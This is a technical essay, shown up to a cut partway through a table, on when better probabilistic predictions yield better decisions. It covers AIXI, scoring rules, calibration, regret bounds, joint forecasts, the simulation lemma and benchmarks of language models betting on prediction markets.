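# From predicting observations to choosing actions: why better predictions can make better decisions, and when they do not

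## The argument from prediction to action, and the terms it needs

A predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to future observations, given what it has observed so far. A weather service is one example. Predicting is different from choosing an action, but a system that can predict what it will observe after each available action can compare the predicted outcomes and take the action whose outcome it prefers. A better predictor should therefore make better decisions.

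This argument underlies AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of a general-purpose AI, which combines a very general predictor with a search over actions. Hutter also funds the Human Knowledge Compression Contest, which offers a prize for compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia text. Its *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* makes the same argument, that predicting the environment well "is key for being able to act well". The rest of acting well requires sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions under uncertainty.

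Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, divides the path from data to action into induction (finding a model that fits the data), prediction, decision and action. A forecast of rain helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella, and taking it does not change the weather. A doctor choosing whether to irradiate or remove a tumour also needs a prediction, but the doctor's action affects what happens next, since the wrong treatment may kill the patient. Hutter calls settings like the umbrella passive and settings like the tumour reactive or active, and says that analysing the active ones is "immensely more involved".

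### The loop of action and observation

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models a system and its surroundings as two parties that take turns. The system puts out an action, the surroundings return an observation, and the next step begins. *Observation* here means whatever reaches the system from outside in one step, including any reward signal. (Hutter's own word for the whole package is "perception" or "input".)

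*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) describes a game simple enough to show all the parts. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses how many will land heads (0, 1 or 2). A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The game then repeats.

The *history* is the sequence of actions and observations up to the present step. After two rounds it might be "guess 1, one head, $1; guess 1, two heads, $0". The *environment* produces observations in response to actions, and we describe it by the probability of each observation given the history and the action. If the coins are fair, a guess of 1 wins with probability 1/2, and guesses of 0 and 2 each win with probability 1/4. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and so is "count the heads so far and switch to 2 once they are frequent enough".

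With fair coins, the first policy is the best. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so the player should guess 2. (Guessing 2 becomes the better choice once the chance of heads exceeds two thirds.) The best action changed only because the probabilities did, since the rules and prizes are the same.

Calling an action "best" requires a *utility*, a number that ranks outcomes. In the game, it is the money won. A loss or a cost is a utility with the sign reversed. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With fair coins, the expected utility is 50 cents for guessing 1 and 25 cents for guessing 0 or 2. *Regret* is the expected utility of the best available action minus that of the chosen action. A player who guesses 2 with fair coins has a regret of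 25 cents, even in a round where two heads come up.

The *horizon* is the number of future steps that a prediction or plan covers. Changing it can reverse which of two systems ranks higher, so comparing them requires choosing how much later steps count. Legg compares a system that finds a reward of 0.5 at once and collects it in every step with one that averages 0.1 for 90 steps while it looks for something better, and then collects 1 in every step. Over 100 steps the first earns 50 and the second 19. They draw level at step 162, and over 1,000 steps the first earns 500 and the second 919. Instead of using a sharp cut-off, one can multiply the weight of reward by a constant factor at each further step. The second system then scores higher only if the factor exceeds about 0.991.

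### Scoring a forecast

*Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the actual outcome. If the forecast is a 30% chance of rain, the log loss is 1.74 bits if it rains and 0.51 bits if it stays dry (with logarithms to base 2). Log loss also corresponds to storage space, which is why a compression prize can serve as a prediction prize. A program can use a predictor that gives a file probability P to store the file in about log(1/P) bits, plus the space for the predictor itself.

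*KL divergence* is the expected extra log loss from using the predicted probabilities instead of the true ones. It is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Predictions to Decisions* that log loss and KL divergence always rank predictors in the same order, because they differ by an amount that does not depend on the predictor. People can estimate log loss from data. KL divergence is useful in proofs, but calculating it requires a reference forecast that nobody has in practice (Wen and colleagues use the forecast that perfect inference from the available data would give).

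Neither score depends on utility, and a small calculation shows how much a score and a regret can differ. Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* gives the rule for a yes-or-no choice, which is to act when the probability of the event passes a threshold that depends only on the losses. Suppose carrying an umbrella brings a loss of 0.2 in any weather and getting wet brings a loss of 1. The threshold is then a 20% chance of rain. Suppose also that the true chance is 30%.

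| Forecast of rain | KL divergence (bits) | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | leave the umbrella | 0.1 |
| 30% | 0 | take it | 0 |
| 90% | 1.49 | take it | 0 |

The forecast of 90% leads to the right choice even though it is by far the least accurate of the three, while the forecast of 10% is much closer to the truth but leads to the wrong choice.

### From sequences to actions

AIXI grew out of a theory of pure prediction. At the Dartmouth conference of 1956, John McCarthy proposed that all mathematical problems share a common form, which is to find an input that makes a given machine compute a desired output. Ray Solomonoff, another participant, objected that predicting how a given sequence continues is a different form of problem. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011), McCarthy wondered whether a machine that printed the beginning of the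 sequence and kept going might supply a reasonable continuation, but the idea went no further there. In hindsight, McCarthy's form resembles a decision problem in which the machine is the environment, the input is an action and the desired output is a preferred observation. Solomonoff went on to work on prediction.

He outlined a solution in a report of November 1960 and developed it in a two-part paper of 1964. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, he treated induction as extrapolating a very long sequence of symbols, and he thought almost every induction problem could be put in this form. His approach led to what is now called the *universal mixture*, a weighted average of the forecasts of a very large class of hypotheses, including every probability distribution that a program can compute. Each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest program halves its starting weight, so simpler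 hypotheses start with more weight. Bayes' rule then adjusts the weights as observations come in.

Legg illustrates the averaging with three hypotheses. A coin has two heads, two tails or one of each, and all three start with equal weight. After four heads in a row, the two-headed coin has a weight of 16/17 and the fair coin 1/17. The probability of a fifth head is therefore 16/17 plus half of 1/17, or 33/34.

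In 1978 Solomonoff proved a bound on the full mixture's errors when a computable probability distribution generates a binary sequence. The squared errors of its forecast probabilities, summed over the whole infinite sequence, have an expected total of at most (ln 2 / 2) × K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the distribution. For a 100-bit program, the bound is about 35. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered binary digits are those of π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. The forecast settles at 1/2 for the random digits and approaches certainty for the digits of π. However, no program can compute the mixture exactly.

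The argument so far concerns sequences that the predictor cannot influence. Legg's examples are the movement of the planets and the stock market, for an investor too small to move prices. A wrong forecast in these cases does not change what comes next. As Hutter puts it, "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it." He moved from prediction to action in two steps. First he attached a loss to each forecast-based choice while keeping the outcome independent of the choice, as with the umbrella. The best strategy is then greedy, meaning that it minimises the expected loss of the present step, because nothing done now affects later ones. Next he let the probability of each observation depend on all earlier actions as well as all earlier observations. The greedy strategy is then no longer enough, since a first move with a high immediate loss may make better moves possible later,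 and the system has to plan.

John von Neumann and Richard Bellman founded sequential decision theory in the 1940s and 1950s. It defines the best policy for any environment whose probabilities are known. Solomonoff's theory dealt with unknown probabilities, but only for an observer that does not act. Hutter combined the two in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He extended the universal mixture so that its predictions are conditional on actions, and substituted it for the true probabilities in decision theory. In the same paper, he wrote that problems such as playing games and optimising a function cannot be reduced to induction, so he did not regard acting as merely a form of prediction.

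Hutter concedes that convergence results are much weaker for the active case than for the passive one, and an example from Legg shows why some of this loss is unavoidable. In the example, one of N buttons gives a reward of 1 whenever it is pressed, and the others give nothing. Specifying the right button takes about log₂ N bits, or 20 bits for a million buttons. In passive prediction, 20 extra bits of complexity add only about 7 to Solomonoff's bound on the total error. A system that has to find the right button by pressing can do no better than to try them one after another, which means about half a million wrong presses on average with a million buttons. This limit applies to every general-purpose system, including AIXI.

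### The seven conditions

Spelled out, the argument from prediction to action needs seven conditions. Each of them can fail.

1. The system's probabilities for future observations are accurate enough for the choice at hand. A modest error may fall on the wrong side of a threshold, as the 10% forecast of rain did.
2. The probabilities cover the whole stretch over which the choice has effects. Wen and colleagues describe two predictors that both give each single toss of a coin a 2/3 chance of heads, yet one treats the tosses as independent and the other expects all heads or all tails, so that ten tails in a row has a probability of 1 in 59,049 for the one and 1 in 3 for the other.
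3. The system can find the best action with the computation it has. Even a chess player who knew the opponent's strategy in detail, Legg remarks, might need considerable effort to find the moves that beat it.
4. The probabilities are accurate for actions the system has never taken. Legg retells Hutter's case of two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward and the other to none, with no way back from either: by the time a system has learned which is which, the knowledge is useless.
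5. The probabilities state what would follow if the system chose the action, rather than what usually accompanies the action. Hospital records may link a drastic treatment with death merely because doctors reserve it for the sickest patients.
6. The probabilities stay accurate when the system acts on them, although the system is part of the world. In Hutter's model the system and the environment have separate working memories that neither can reach into, whereas a real predictor runs on hardware inside the world it predicts, and a large investor who buys on a price forecast moves the price.
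7. The system can rank outcomes and recognise them in its observations. Hutter's model supplies the ranking through the reward signal, and a signal can be high when the outcome it should indicate has not occurred.

If all seven hold, the chosen action is close to the best available. The proof takes one line. Let a stand for an action, or for a whole policy where the choice extends over many steps. Write V(a) for its true expected utility and V̂(a) for the figure that the system computes from its own probabilities. Conditions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 keep these two figures within some small distance ε of each other for every a, provided that the system averages the right utilities, which is condition 7. Condition 3 ensures that the computed figure for the chosen action, â, is within a small δ of the highest computed figure. If a* is the truly best action, then

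$$V(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat a) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat V(a^*) - \delta - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V(a^*) - 2\varepsilon - \delta .$$

The regret is therefore at most 2ε + δ. The error ε counts twice because the system may overrate the action it takes and also underrate the one it passes over. The proof requires the error bound to hold for every action a. Accuracy on average over the actions is not enough, because a search for the highest estimate will select even a single bad action if that action is overrated by enough.

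## How much a more accurate forecast improves a decision

Carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather, so the same forecast applies whether or not someone carries one. We can therefore calculate exactly how much worse a forecasting error makes the decision. This is harder when the forecast changes the outcome, as predicting a bank run may.

Suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 in any weather and getting wet is a loss of 4. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 4p, so carrying it is better when p is above 0.25.

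If the forecast and the true chance fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the regret is 4 times the distance from the true chance to the threshold. This distance is smaller than the forecast's error, so a forecast that is off by 0.05 leads to a regret of at most 0.2 a day. Small errors do limited damage because they change the choice only when the two actions are almost equally good.

### A guarantee for every utility

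Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let the system take the action with the highest expected utility according to its forecast. Then

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{2 \times \text{KL divergence}} ,$$

with the KL divergence in natural logarithms (one bit is 0.693 of these units, called nats). The bound holds for any number of actions and outcomes, and also for a joint forecast of many observations.

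The proof goes through the *total variation distance* D, which is the largest difference between the forecast probability and the true probability of any event. For rain or no rain, it is just the error in the chance of rain. Replacing the forecast with the truth moves an amount D of probability from some outcomes to others. Since no outcome is worth more than 1 or less than 0, this changes the expected utility of an action by at most D. D therefore takes the place of ε in the proof that followed the seven conditions, and if the search for the best action is exact, the regret is at most 2D. (The published proof equates the predicted and true utility of the chosen action without justifying the step, but counting the error for both actions gives the same bound.)

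Pinsker's inequality then connects D with the KL divergence:

$$D \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{KL divergence}} .$$

A little calculus proves the inequality for two outcomes. Let p be the true chance and q the forecast. As q varies, the KL divergence has slope (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), and 2(q − p)² has slope 4(q − p). Both functions are zero at q = p. Because q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the KL divergence rises at least as steeply as 2(q − p)² when q moves away from p in either direction, so it is at least 2(q − p)². Rearranging gives the inequality. With more than two outcomes, one can split them into those whose chances the forecast underestimates and the rest. Treating each group as a single outcome leaves D unchanged and cannot increase the KL divergence, so the inequality still holds.

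The bound can be almost exact. Suppose a correct guess about a coin is worth 1, the true chance of heads is 0.6, and the forecast is 0.499. The system guesses tails and has a regret of 0.2, while the bound is 0.203, so no general guarantee could be much tighter. Because the bound depends on the square root of the KL divergence, halving the guaranteed regret requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. A guarantee of 0.1 requires a divergence of 0.005 nats, and a guarantee of 0.01 requires 0.00005. Above 0.5 nats, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible regret, and so guarantees nothing.

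Since Wen and colleagues measure the divergence from the forecast that perfect inference would draw from the available data, the regret in their bound is relative to the best decision that those data allow. A shortage of data is a separate loss. For a long series of decisions, the universal mixture's guarantee covers this loss too. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, shows that the mixture's KL divergences from the true distribution, summed over a whole sequence, have an expected total of at most ln(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the true distribution. Together with the square-root bound, this limits the average regret over n decisions to

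$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln (1/w)}{n}} .$$

If the starting weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is 0.12 after 10,000 decisions and 0.012 after a million. In betting games, Hutter finds that the mixture's average profit approaches the best possible average at the same rate, 1/√n. If a bettor who knows the true probabilities can make a steady profit, a bettor who uses the mixture eventually can too. These results hold only if the mixture includes the true distribution or one close to it.

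### Why a better score can go with a worse decision

The guarantee limits regret, but a forecast with a lower KL divergence can still lead a particular user to a worse decision. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.3. A forecast of 0.24 has a KL divergence of 0.009 nats, and a forecast of 0.6 has a divergence of 0.184 nats, about twenty times as much. But the forecast of 0.24 leads the user to leave the umbrella at home, for an expected loss of 1.2, while the forecast of 0.6 leads the user to carry it, for a loss of 1. The guarantee allows a regret of up to 0.55 for the forecast of 0.24 and 2.4 for the forecast of 0.6, and the actual regrets are 0.2 and 0.

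The forecast of 0.24 still scores better than 0.6 because it would mislead fewer users overall. Suppose each user loses 1 if the event catches them unprepared and t if they take the precaution, where t varies from user to user. Each should then act when the probability of the event is above t. The forecast of 0.24 misleads only users whose thresholds lie between 0.24 and 0.3, while the forecast of 0.6 misleads those between 0.3 and 0.6. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that is 6% of users, including the person with the umbrella, against 30%.

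A misled user has a regret of |p − t|. Adding up these regrets, with a weight w(t) for the number of users at each threshold, gives

$$\left| \int_q^p (p-t)\, w(t)\, dt \right| .$$

With a constant weight of 2, this equals (p − q)², the expected loss from an imperfect forecast under the *Brier score*. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). With a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), it equals the KL divergence, which is the corresponding expected loss under log loss. Log loss therefore gives a user with a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a user with a threshold of 50%, which makes it a better fit than the Brier score for people who guard against rare disasters.

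Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Leonard Savage set out their general theory in 1971, and Mark Schervish showed in 1989 how to build them as averages over threshold decisions. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, prove two results that make the connection tight. If a user always takes the best action according to the forecast, the user's own loss is a proper scoring rule. And every bounded proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of rules that each have a single threshold, apart from a term that does not affect comparisons. Choosing a score thus amounts to choosing a population of users. (With four or more possible outcomes, they show, no family of building blocks with finitely many parameters is enough.)

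Forecasts with a better score can lead to worse decisions even over a long series, and even when they do not narrowly miss the decision threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a series in which an event happens half the time. One forecaster always gives a probability of 0 or 1 and is right on 80% of occasions, for a Brier score of 0.2. Another always gives 1/2, for a score of 0.25 (lower is better). A user gains 0.9 by acting when the event happens and loses 0.1 by acting when it does not. If the user does not act, they lose 0.9 when the event happens and gain 0.1 when it does not. This user should therefore act whenever the chance exceeds 10%. With the constant forecast of 1/2, the user always acts and earns 0.4 per round on average. With the better-scoring forecasts, the user earns 0.3. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a similar failure for every bounded proper scoring rule.

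### What calibration guarantees

The user in this example loses money by treating the forecast probabilities as correct. When the forecaster gives a probability of 0, the event still happens 20% of the time, which is above the user's threshold for acting. Someone who knew this would act every time and earn 0.4.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events given any particular probability happen with that frequency, so that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For each probability the forecaster used over T rounds, there may be a gap between the expected and actual number of events, and the calibration error is the sum of these gaps. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a user's utilities lie between −1 and 1, the total utility from following the forecasts is at most 4 times this error below the total from acting on the event's overall frequency. The same limit applies to how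 much the user could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, such as carrying an umbrella whenever the forecasts led them to leave it at home.

Calibration is possible even when an adversary picks the events, as long as the forecaster randomises. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the adversary can make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below one half. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra gave a method that keeps the total calibration error over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3), so cutting the average error to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no method can do better than the order of T^0.528.

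Users do not need full calibration. Suppose a forecaster moves each forecast of 1/2 towards the eventual outcome by a tiny amount, different every time. Each forecast then occurs only once, so the calibration error becomes huge, but no user is worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define *U-calibration* error as the largest regret of any user with bounded utility, again compared with acting on the overall frequency. They give a randomised method that keeps this error to the order of √T over T rounds, so cutting the average error per round to a tenth takes only about a hundred times as many rounds. A forecaster who knew the user's utility in advance could not achieve a better rate.

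Calibration matters more when users stake more on more confident forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares two forecasters of an event that happens half the time, when contracts on either outcome cost 50 cents. The first always gives a probability of 0 or 1 and is nearly always right. The second gives 0 or 2/3 and is perfectly calibrated, but has a much worse Brier score. The second is still more useful to a bettor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, because the first would lead this bettor to stake everything every time and lose it all after a single error.

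But a calibrated forecast may contain little information. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated. The person with the umbrella would carry it every day, at a cost of 1 a day. Someone who knew each day's weather in advance would carry it only on wet days, at an average cost of 0.3 a day.

### When one source is better for everyone

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved when one source of information is at least as good as another for every user, whatever their utility and initial beliefs. This is true exactly when someone who sees only the first source's signals could imitate the second source by adding noise that does not depend on the outcome. For example, anyone with a more informative calibrated forecast can ignore it and announce 30% every day, so the constant forecast of 30% cannot be better for anyone.

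In many pairs of sources, neither source meets the condition relative to the other. Suppose forecaster A gives a 10% chance of rain on half the days and 50% on the other half, while forecaster B gives 0% on a fifth of the days and 37.5% on the rest. Both are calibrated, and it rains on 30% of days.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.188 |
| Log loss (bits) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Average cost if getting wet costs 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
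| Average cost if getting wet costs 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Carrying the umbrella is a loss of 1 for every user. A ranks above B on both scores, and a user whose loss from getting wet is 4 also does better with A. But a user whose loss from getting wet is 20 should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 5%. This user does better with B, because they would carry the umbrella every day with A's forecasts but can leave it at home on a fifth of the days with B's. Adding noise to A's forecasts cannot produce B's, because A never rules out rain. Adding noise to B's cannot produce A's either, because no mixture of B's forecasts gives a group of days on which it rains half the time.

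When Blackwell's condition holds and the forecasts are calibrated, all proper scoring rules agree on which source is at least as good, because each rule averages over users and every user does at least as well with that source. Two forecasters who use different evidence seldom meet the condition. The theorem also assumes that users know how to interpret the signals. A forecaster who gives 24% whenever the true chance is 30% does no harm to a user who knows to read 24% as 30%.

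### Language models that forecast and bet

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Buying at 50 cents is profitable on average only if the chance exceeds 50%, so the price acts as the threshold for buying. Yang and colleagues use such contracts in Prophet Arena, an ongoing test of language models on questions from the US exchange Kalshi. Their 2025 results cover 1,367 events, 76% of them in sport, with 72,136 yes-or-no contracts. Every model gets the same market prices and the same news reports, collected by another model, and then gives a probability for each contract. Yang and colleagues exclude forecasts from the last three hours before an outcome is known, because those mostly test access to the latest news.

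Yang and colleagues score the forecasts by Brier score, calibration error and the return on simulated bets. The bettor stakes $1 on every contract, on whichever side is cheaper relative to the model's probability. A return of 1 means the bettor breaks even. The table gives the Brier score and the return for the five models they single out and three others, with ranks among all 23 models and settings.

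| Model | Brier score | Rank | Return per $1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 | 6 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 5 | 0.864 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 9 | 0.982 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 10 | 0.909 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 0.197 | 14 | 0.883 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 15 | 0.970 | 2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 19 | 0.805 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 23 | 0.884 | 13 |
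| Market prices | 0.187 | – | 0.899 | – |

All 23 models lose money. Among the five that Yang and colleagues single out, the two rankings agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.7 (1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation). Across all 23, the correlation is only 0.15.

That low figure is weak evidence that accuracy and profit are unrelated, because the returns are noisy. They all lie between 0.81 and 0.98, with 95% margins of error from about ±0.04 to ±0.12, so most of the differences in the return ranking could be luck. A $1 bet at a price of 2 cents pays $50 if it wins, so a few long shots can determine a model's rank. Yang and colleagues also report Sharpe ratios, which divide the average gain by its volatility, and these have a rank correlation of 0.38 with the Brier score. But every ratio is negative, so of two models with the same average loss, the one with more volatile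 returns scores better.

The two rankings can also differ for a systematic reason. Which way to bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price, much as the decision to carry an umbrella depends only on whether rain is likely enough to justify carrying it. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true chance of 60% and a contract that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the event happens. A forecast of 45% has a better expected Brier score than one of 90% (0.26 against 0.33), but it leads to a bet against the event, which loses an average of 10 cents per contract, while the 90% forecast leads to a bet on the event, which gains an average of 10 cents.

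Over many questions, a forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money betting against it. Suppose that on each of ten questions the price is 0.50, the true chance is 0.55 and the forecast is 0.49. On an eleventh, the price is again 0.50, but the true chance and the forecast are both 0.90. The forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market over all eleven questions because of the eleventh. But a bettor who buys one contract per question, on the side the forecast favors, expects to lose 5 cents on each of the first ten and gain 40 cents on the last, for a total loss of 10 cents.

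The cure is to bet more when the forecast is further from the price. Let m be the price, f the forecast and p the true chance, and let the bettor buy f − m contracts (or m − f contracts on the opposite outcome, if f is lower). Before fees, the expected profit is

$$(f-m)(p-m) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m-p)^2-(f-p)^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}(f-m)^2 .$$

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage over the market in expected Brier score, and the last term is never negative. Anyone who is more accurate than the market on average therefore has a positive expected profit under this rule. In the example with eleven questions, the rule turns the loss into a gain of 15.5 cents.

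*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) develops a general theory of "proper" betting strategies. It reports that, across thousands of archived AI forecasts, only proper betting reliably turned accuracy into returns. In a live trial on Kalshi, an agent running on Gemini 3 traded in 129 markets over 26 trading days and made a trimmed return of 24.2%, which excludes extreme results. The trial was too small to distinguish skill from a lucky month, and the theory covers only expected profit.

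Because of trading costs, a model may improve on every forecasting measure and still earn less. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) points out that a small change in a forecast's confidence can cause a large change in how much a system trades.

Picking the most profitable forecaster after the fact also rewards luck. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that a forecaster is more likely to win a contest by making confident bets that all depend on the same unknown than by giving honest probabilities. The paper recommends testing over several separate periods. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in the 2024 US elections, a trader who believed the prices on Polymarket, another exchange, and traded against Kalshi would have made 73 cents per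 dollar on the national presidential race and 49 cents in the battleground states, but lost money on the races for governor. There was only one national race, and Donald Trump won all seven battleground states, so the large profits amount to little more than one successful bet.

Scoring each forecast separately also misses conflicts between forecasts. If a model gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise and a 45% chance that it will not, a person who buys both bets at those odds pays $1.05 for a certain $1. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests 15 models for these conflicts. In the basic test, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions on each of 100 stock-days (one stock on one day). A trader who exploited the conflicts could have made a guaranteed profit averaging 0.2% of the amount staked, and at least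 1% on 6 of the stock-days. Rounding could account for a profit of no more than 0.005%.

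## Predicting a long stretch of observations instead of the next one

The decision to carry an umbrella depends on one day's weather, but the decision to start a two-week harvest depends on all fourteen days and how the wet ones are grouped, since a farmer may cope with scattered showers but lose the crop to four wet days in a row. A predictor can describe such a stretch in three ways. *Separate forecasts* give the chance of rain for each day on its own. A *joint forecast* gives a probability for every possible sequence of wet and dry days. *Step-by-step forecasts* give the chance of rain for each day given every possible history of the days before it.

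Step-by-step forecasts determine the joint forecast. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;=\; P(x_1)\; P(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots P(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}) .$$

Separate forecasts for each observation do not determine the probability of a whole sequence. If each of two days has a 50% chance of rain, the chance that it rains on both is 50% if the two days always have the same weather, 25% if they are independent, and zero if it always rains on exactly one of them.

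The two coin predictors that Wen and colleagues describe give the same forecasts when each toss is predicted separately, but their forecasts differ from the second toss onwards when each one takes the earlier tosses into account. After one tail, the predictor that treats the tosses as independent still gives heads a probability of 2/3, while the predictor that allows only all heads or all tails gives heads a probability of zero.

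### When separate forecasts are enough

Separate forecasts of each observation are enough to evaluate a plan if the plan is fixed in advance and its utility is a sum of terms that each depend on one observation. This works because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the observations depend on each other. Separate forecasts can fail when the utility depends on a combination of observations, or when a later action should depend on an earlier observation.

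To illustrate the first problem, Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films out of four to a new user. The user is equally likely to be either of two types. The table gives the chance that the user enjoys each film.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 100% | 0% | 73% | 50% |
| Type B | 0% | 100% | 50% | 73% |
| Type unknown | 50% | 50% | 62% | 62% |

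Suppose the service succeeds if the user enjoys at least one film. The separate forecasts in the last row would lead it to recommend films 3 and 4. But a user of either type then has a 13% chance of enjoying neither, whereas a user is almost certain to enjoy at least one of films 1 and 2. If the aim were to maximise the number of films enjoyed, films 3 and 4 would be the right choice, because the user would enjoy about 1.2 of them on average, compared with 1 of films 1 and 2. For a user of known type, enjoying one film is independent of enjoying another, so the films are related only because the service does not know the type.

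The second problem arises in a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard model of learning by trial in which a system repeatedly chooses one of several slot-machine arms. In Wen and colleagues' example, every arm but one pays $1 on half of its pulls, at random. The remaining arm either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. Every arm therefore has the same forecast for its next pull. Over 100 pulls, a system that keeps to ordinary arms earns $50 on average, while one that tries the special arm first, stays with it if it pays and otherwise switches to an ordinary arm earns $74.75. Forecasting two pulls together is enough to identify the special arm, because two wins in a row have a probability of 1/2 for that arm and 1/4 for the others. Without that forecast, a system can only try arms until it finds the special one, which takes longer the more arms there are.

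Wen and colleagues also prove that accurate joint forecasts are enough for good exploration in bandits whose arms either pay or do not. They use a form of *Thompson sampling*, in which the system draws one imagined set of payout rates from its forecasts and pulls the arm that is best in that set. With K arms and joint forecasts that cover τ future outcomes of every arm, with a divergence of at most ε nats, the average regret per pull over T pulls is at most

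$$\sqrt{\frac{K \ln K}{2T}} + \frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{2\varepsilon} .$$

The first term shrinks as the system gains experience, but the other two do not. For ten arms, bringing each of those two terms down to 0.1 takes forecasts of 5,000 outcomes per arm, with a divergence of 0.005 nats over the whole stretch. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the example with the special arm needed far less.

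A system that only forecasts the next observation may still need information about the joint forecast. Wen and colleagues consider a predictor that updates its memory after each observation and cannot return to the raw data. They prove that if its remaining forecasts fall short of perfect inference by at most ε nats in total, its memory must already hold all but ε nats of the information that past data contain about the whole remaining sequence. For example, a predictor of the coin that always lands heads or always lands tails has to remember which side came up.

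### How small errors add up

KL divergence also has a chain rule, under which the divergence of a joint forecast is the sum of the expected divergences of its steps, with expectations taken over histories that the true environment generates. The square-root bound on regret then applies to the total. If each step has a divergence of 0.001 nats, 100 steps have 0.1 nats, and the bound on regret is √0.2, or about 0.45, when the utility of the whole stretch lies between 0 and 1. At 500 steps the bound reaches 1, the largest possible regret, so the bound is uninformative for stretches of that length or longer. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 over 1,000 steps would require a divergence of 0.000005 nats per step.

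A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 52.2% chance of heads has a divergence of 0.001 nats. This error hardly matters for a bet on one toss. But for a bet that more than half of 100 tosses will be heads, the true chance is 46%, and the forecaster puts it at 64%. For 1,000 tosses, the true chance is 49%, and the forecaster puts it at 92%.

The *simulation lemma* is the corresponding result for systems that act. It concerns environments in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, and each step brings a reward. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in 2002, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Suppose a model of an environment with N states has every transition probability and every average reward right to within α. The total reward of any policy over T steps, as calculated in the model, is then within ε of its true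 value, provided that α is at most of the order of

$$\left( \frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,G} \right)^{2} ,$$

where G is the largest total reward possible in T steps. Doubling the number of states therefore requires probabilities four times as accurate. Kearns and Singh used the lemma to work out how often a learning system has to visit a state before it can rely on its estimates there.

The usual modern version discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model has the right rewards, and D is the largest total variation distance between its forecast of the next state and the truth. The model's estimate of any policy's value is wrong by at most γD/(1 − γ)². Since the largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), the error is at most a fraction γD/(1 − γ) of it. This bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which approximates the number of steps the plan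 covers.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this version of the bound is looser than necessary over long horizons. The proof of that version allows the model to misplace a further amount D of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the model's distribution over states and the true one. At least a fraction 1 − D of the overlap remains after each step, so the overlap is at least (1 − D)ᵗ after t steps. The table compares the bounds for a discount factor of 0.99, or about 100 steps.

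| Error per step, D | Usual bound (share of maximum value) | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
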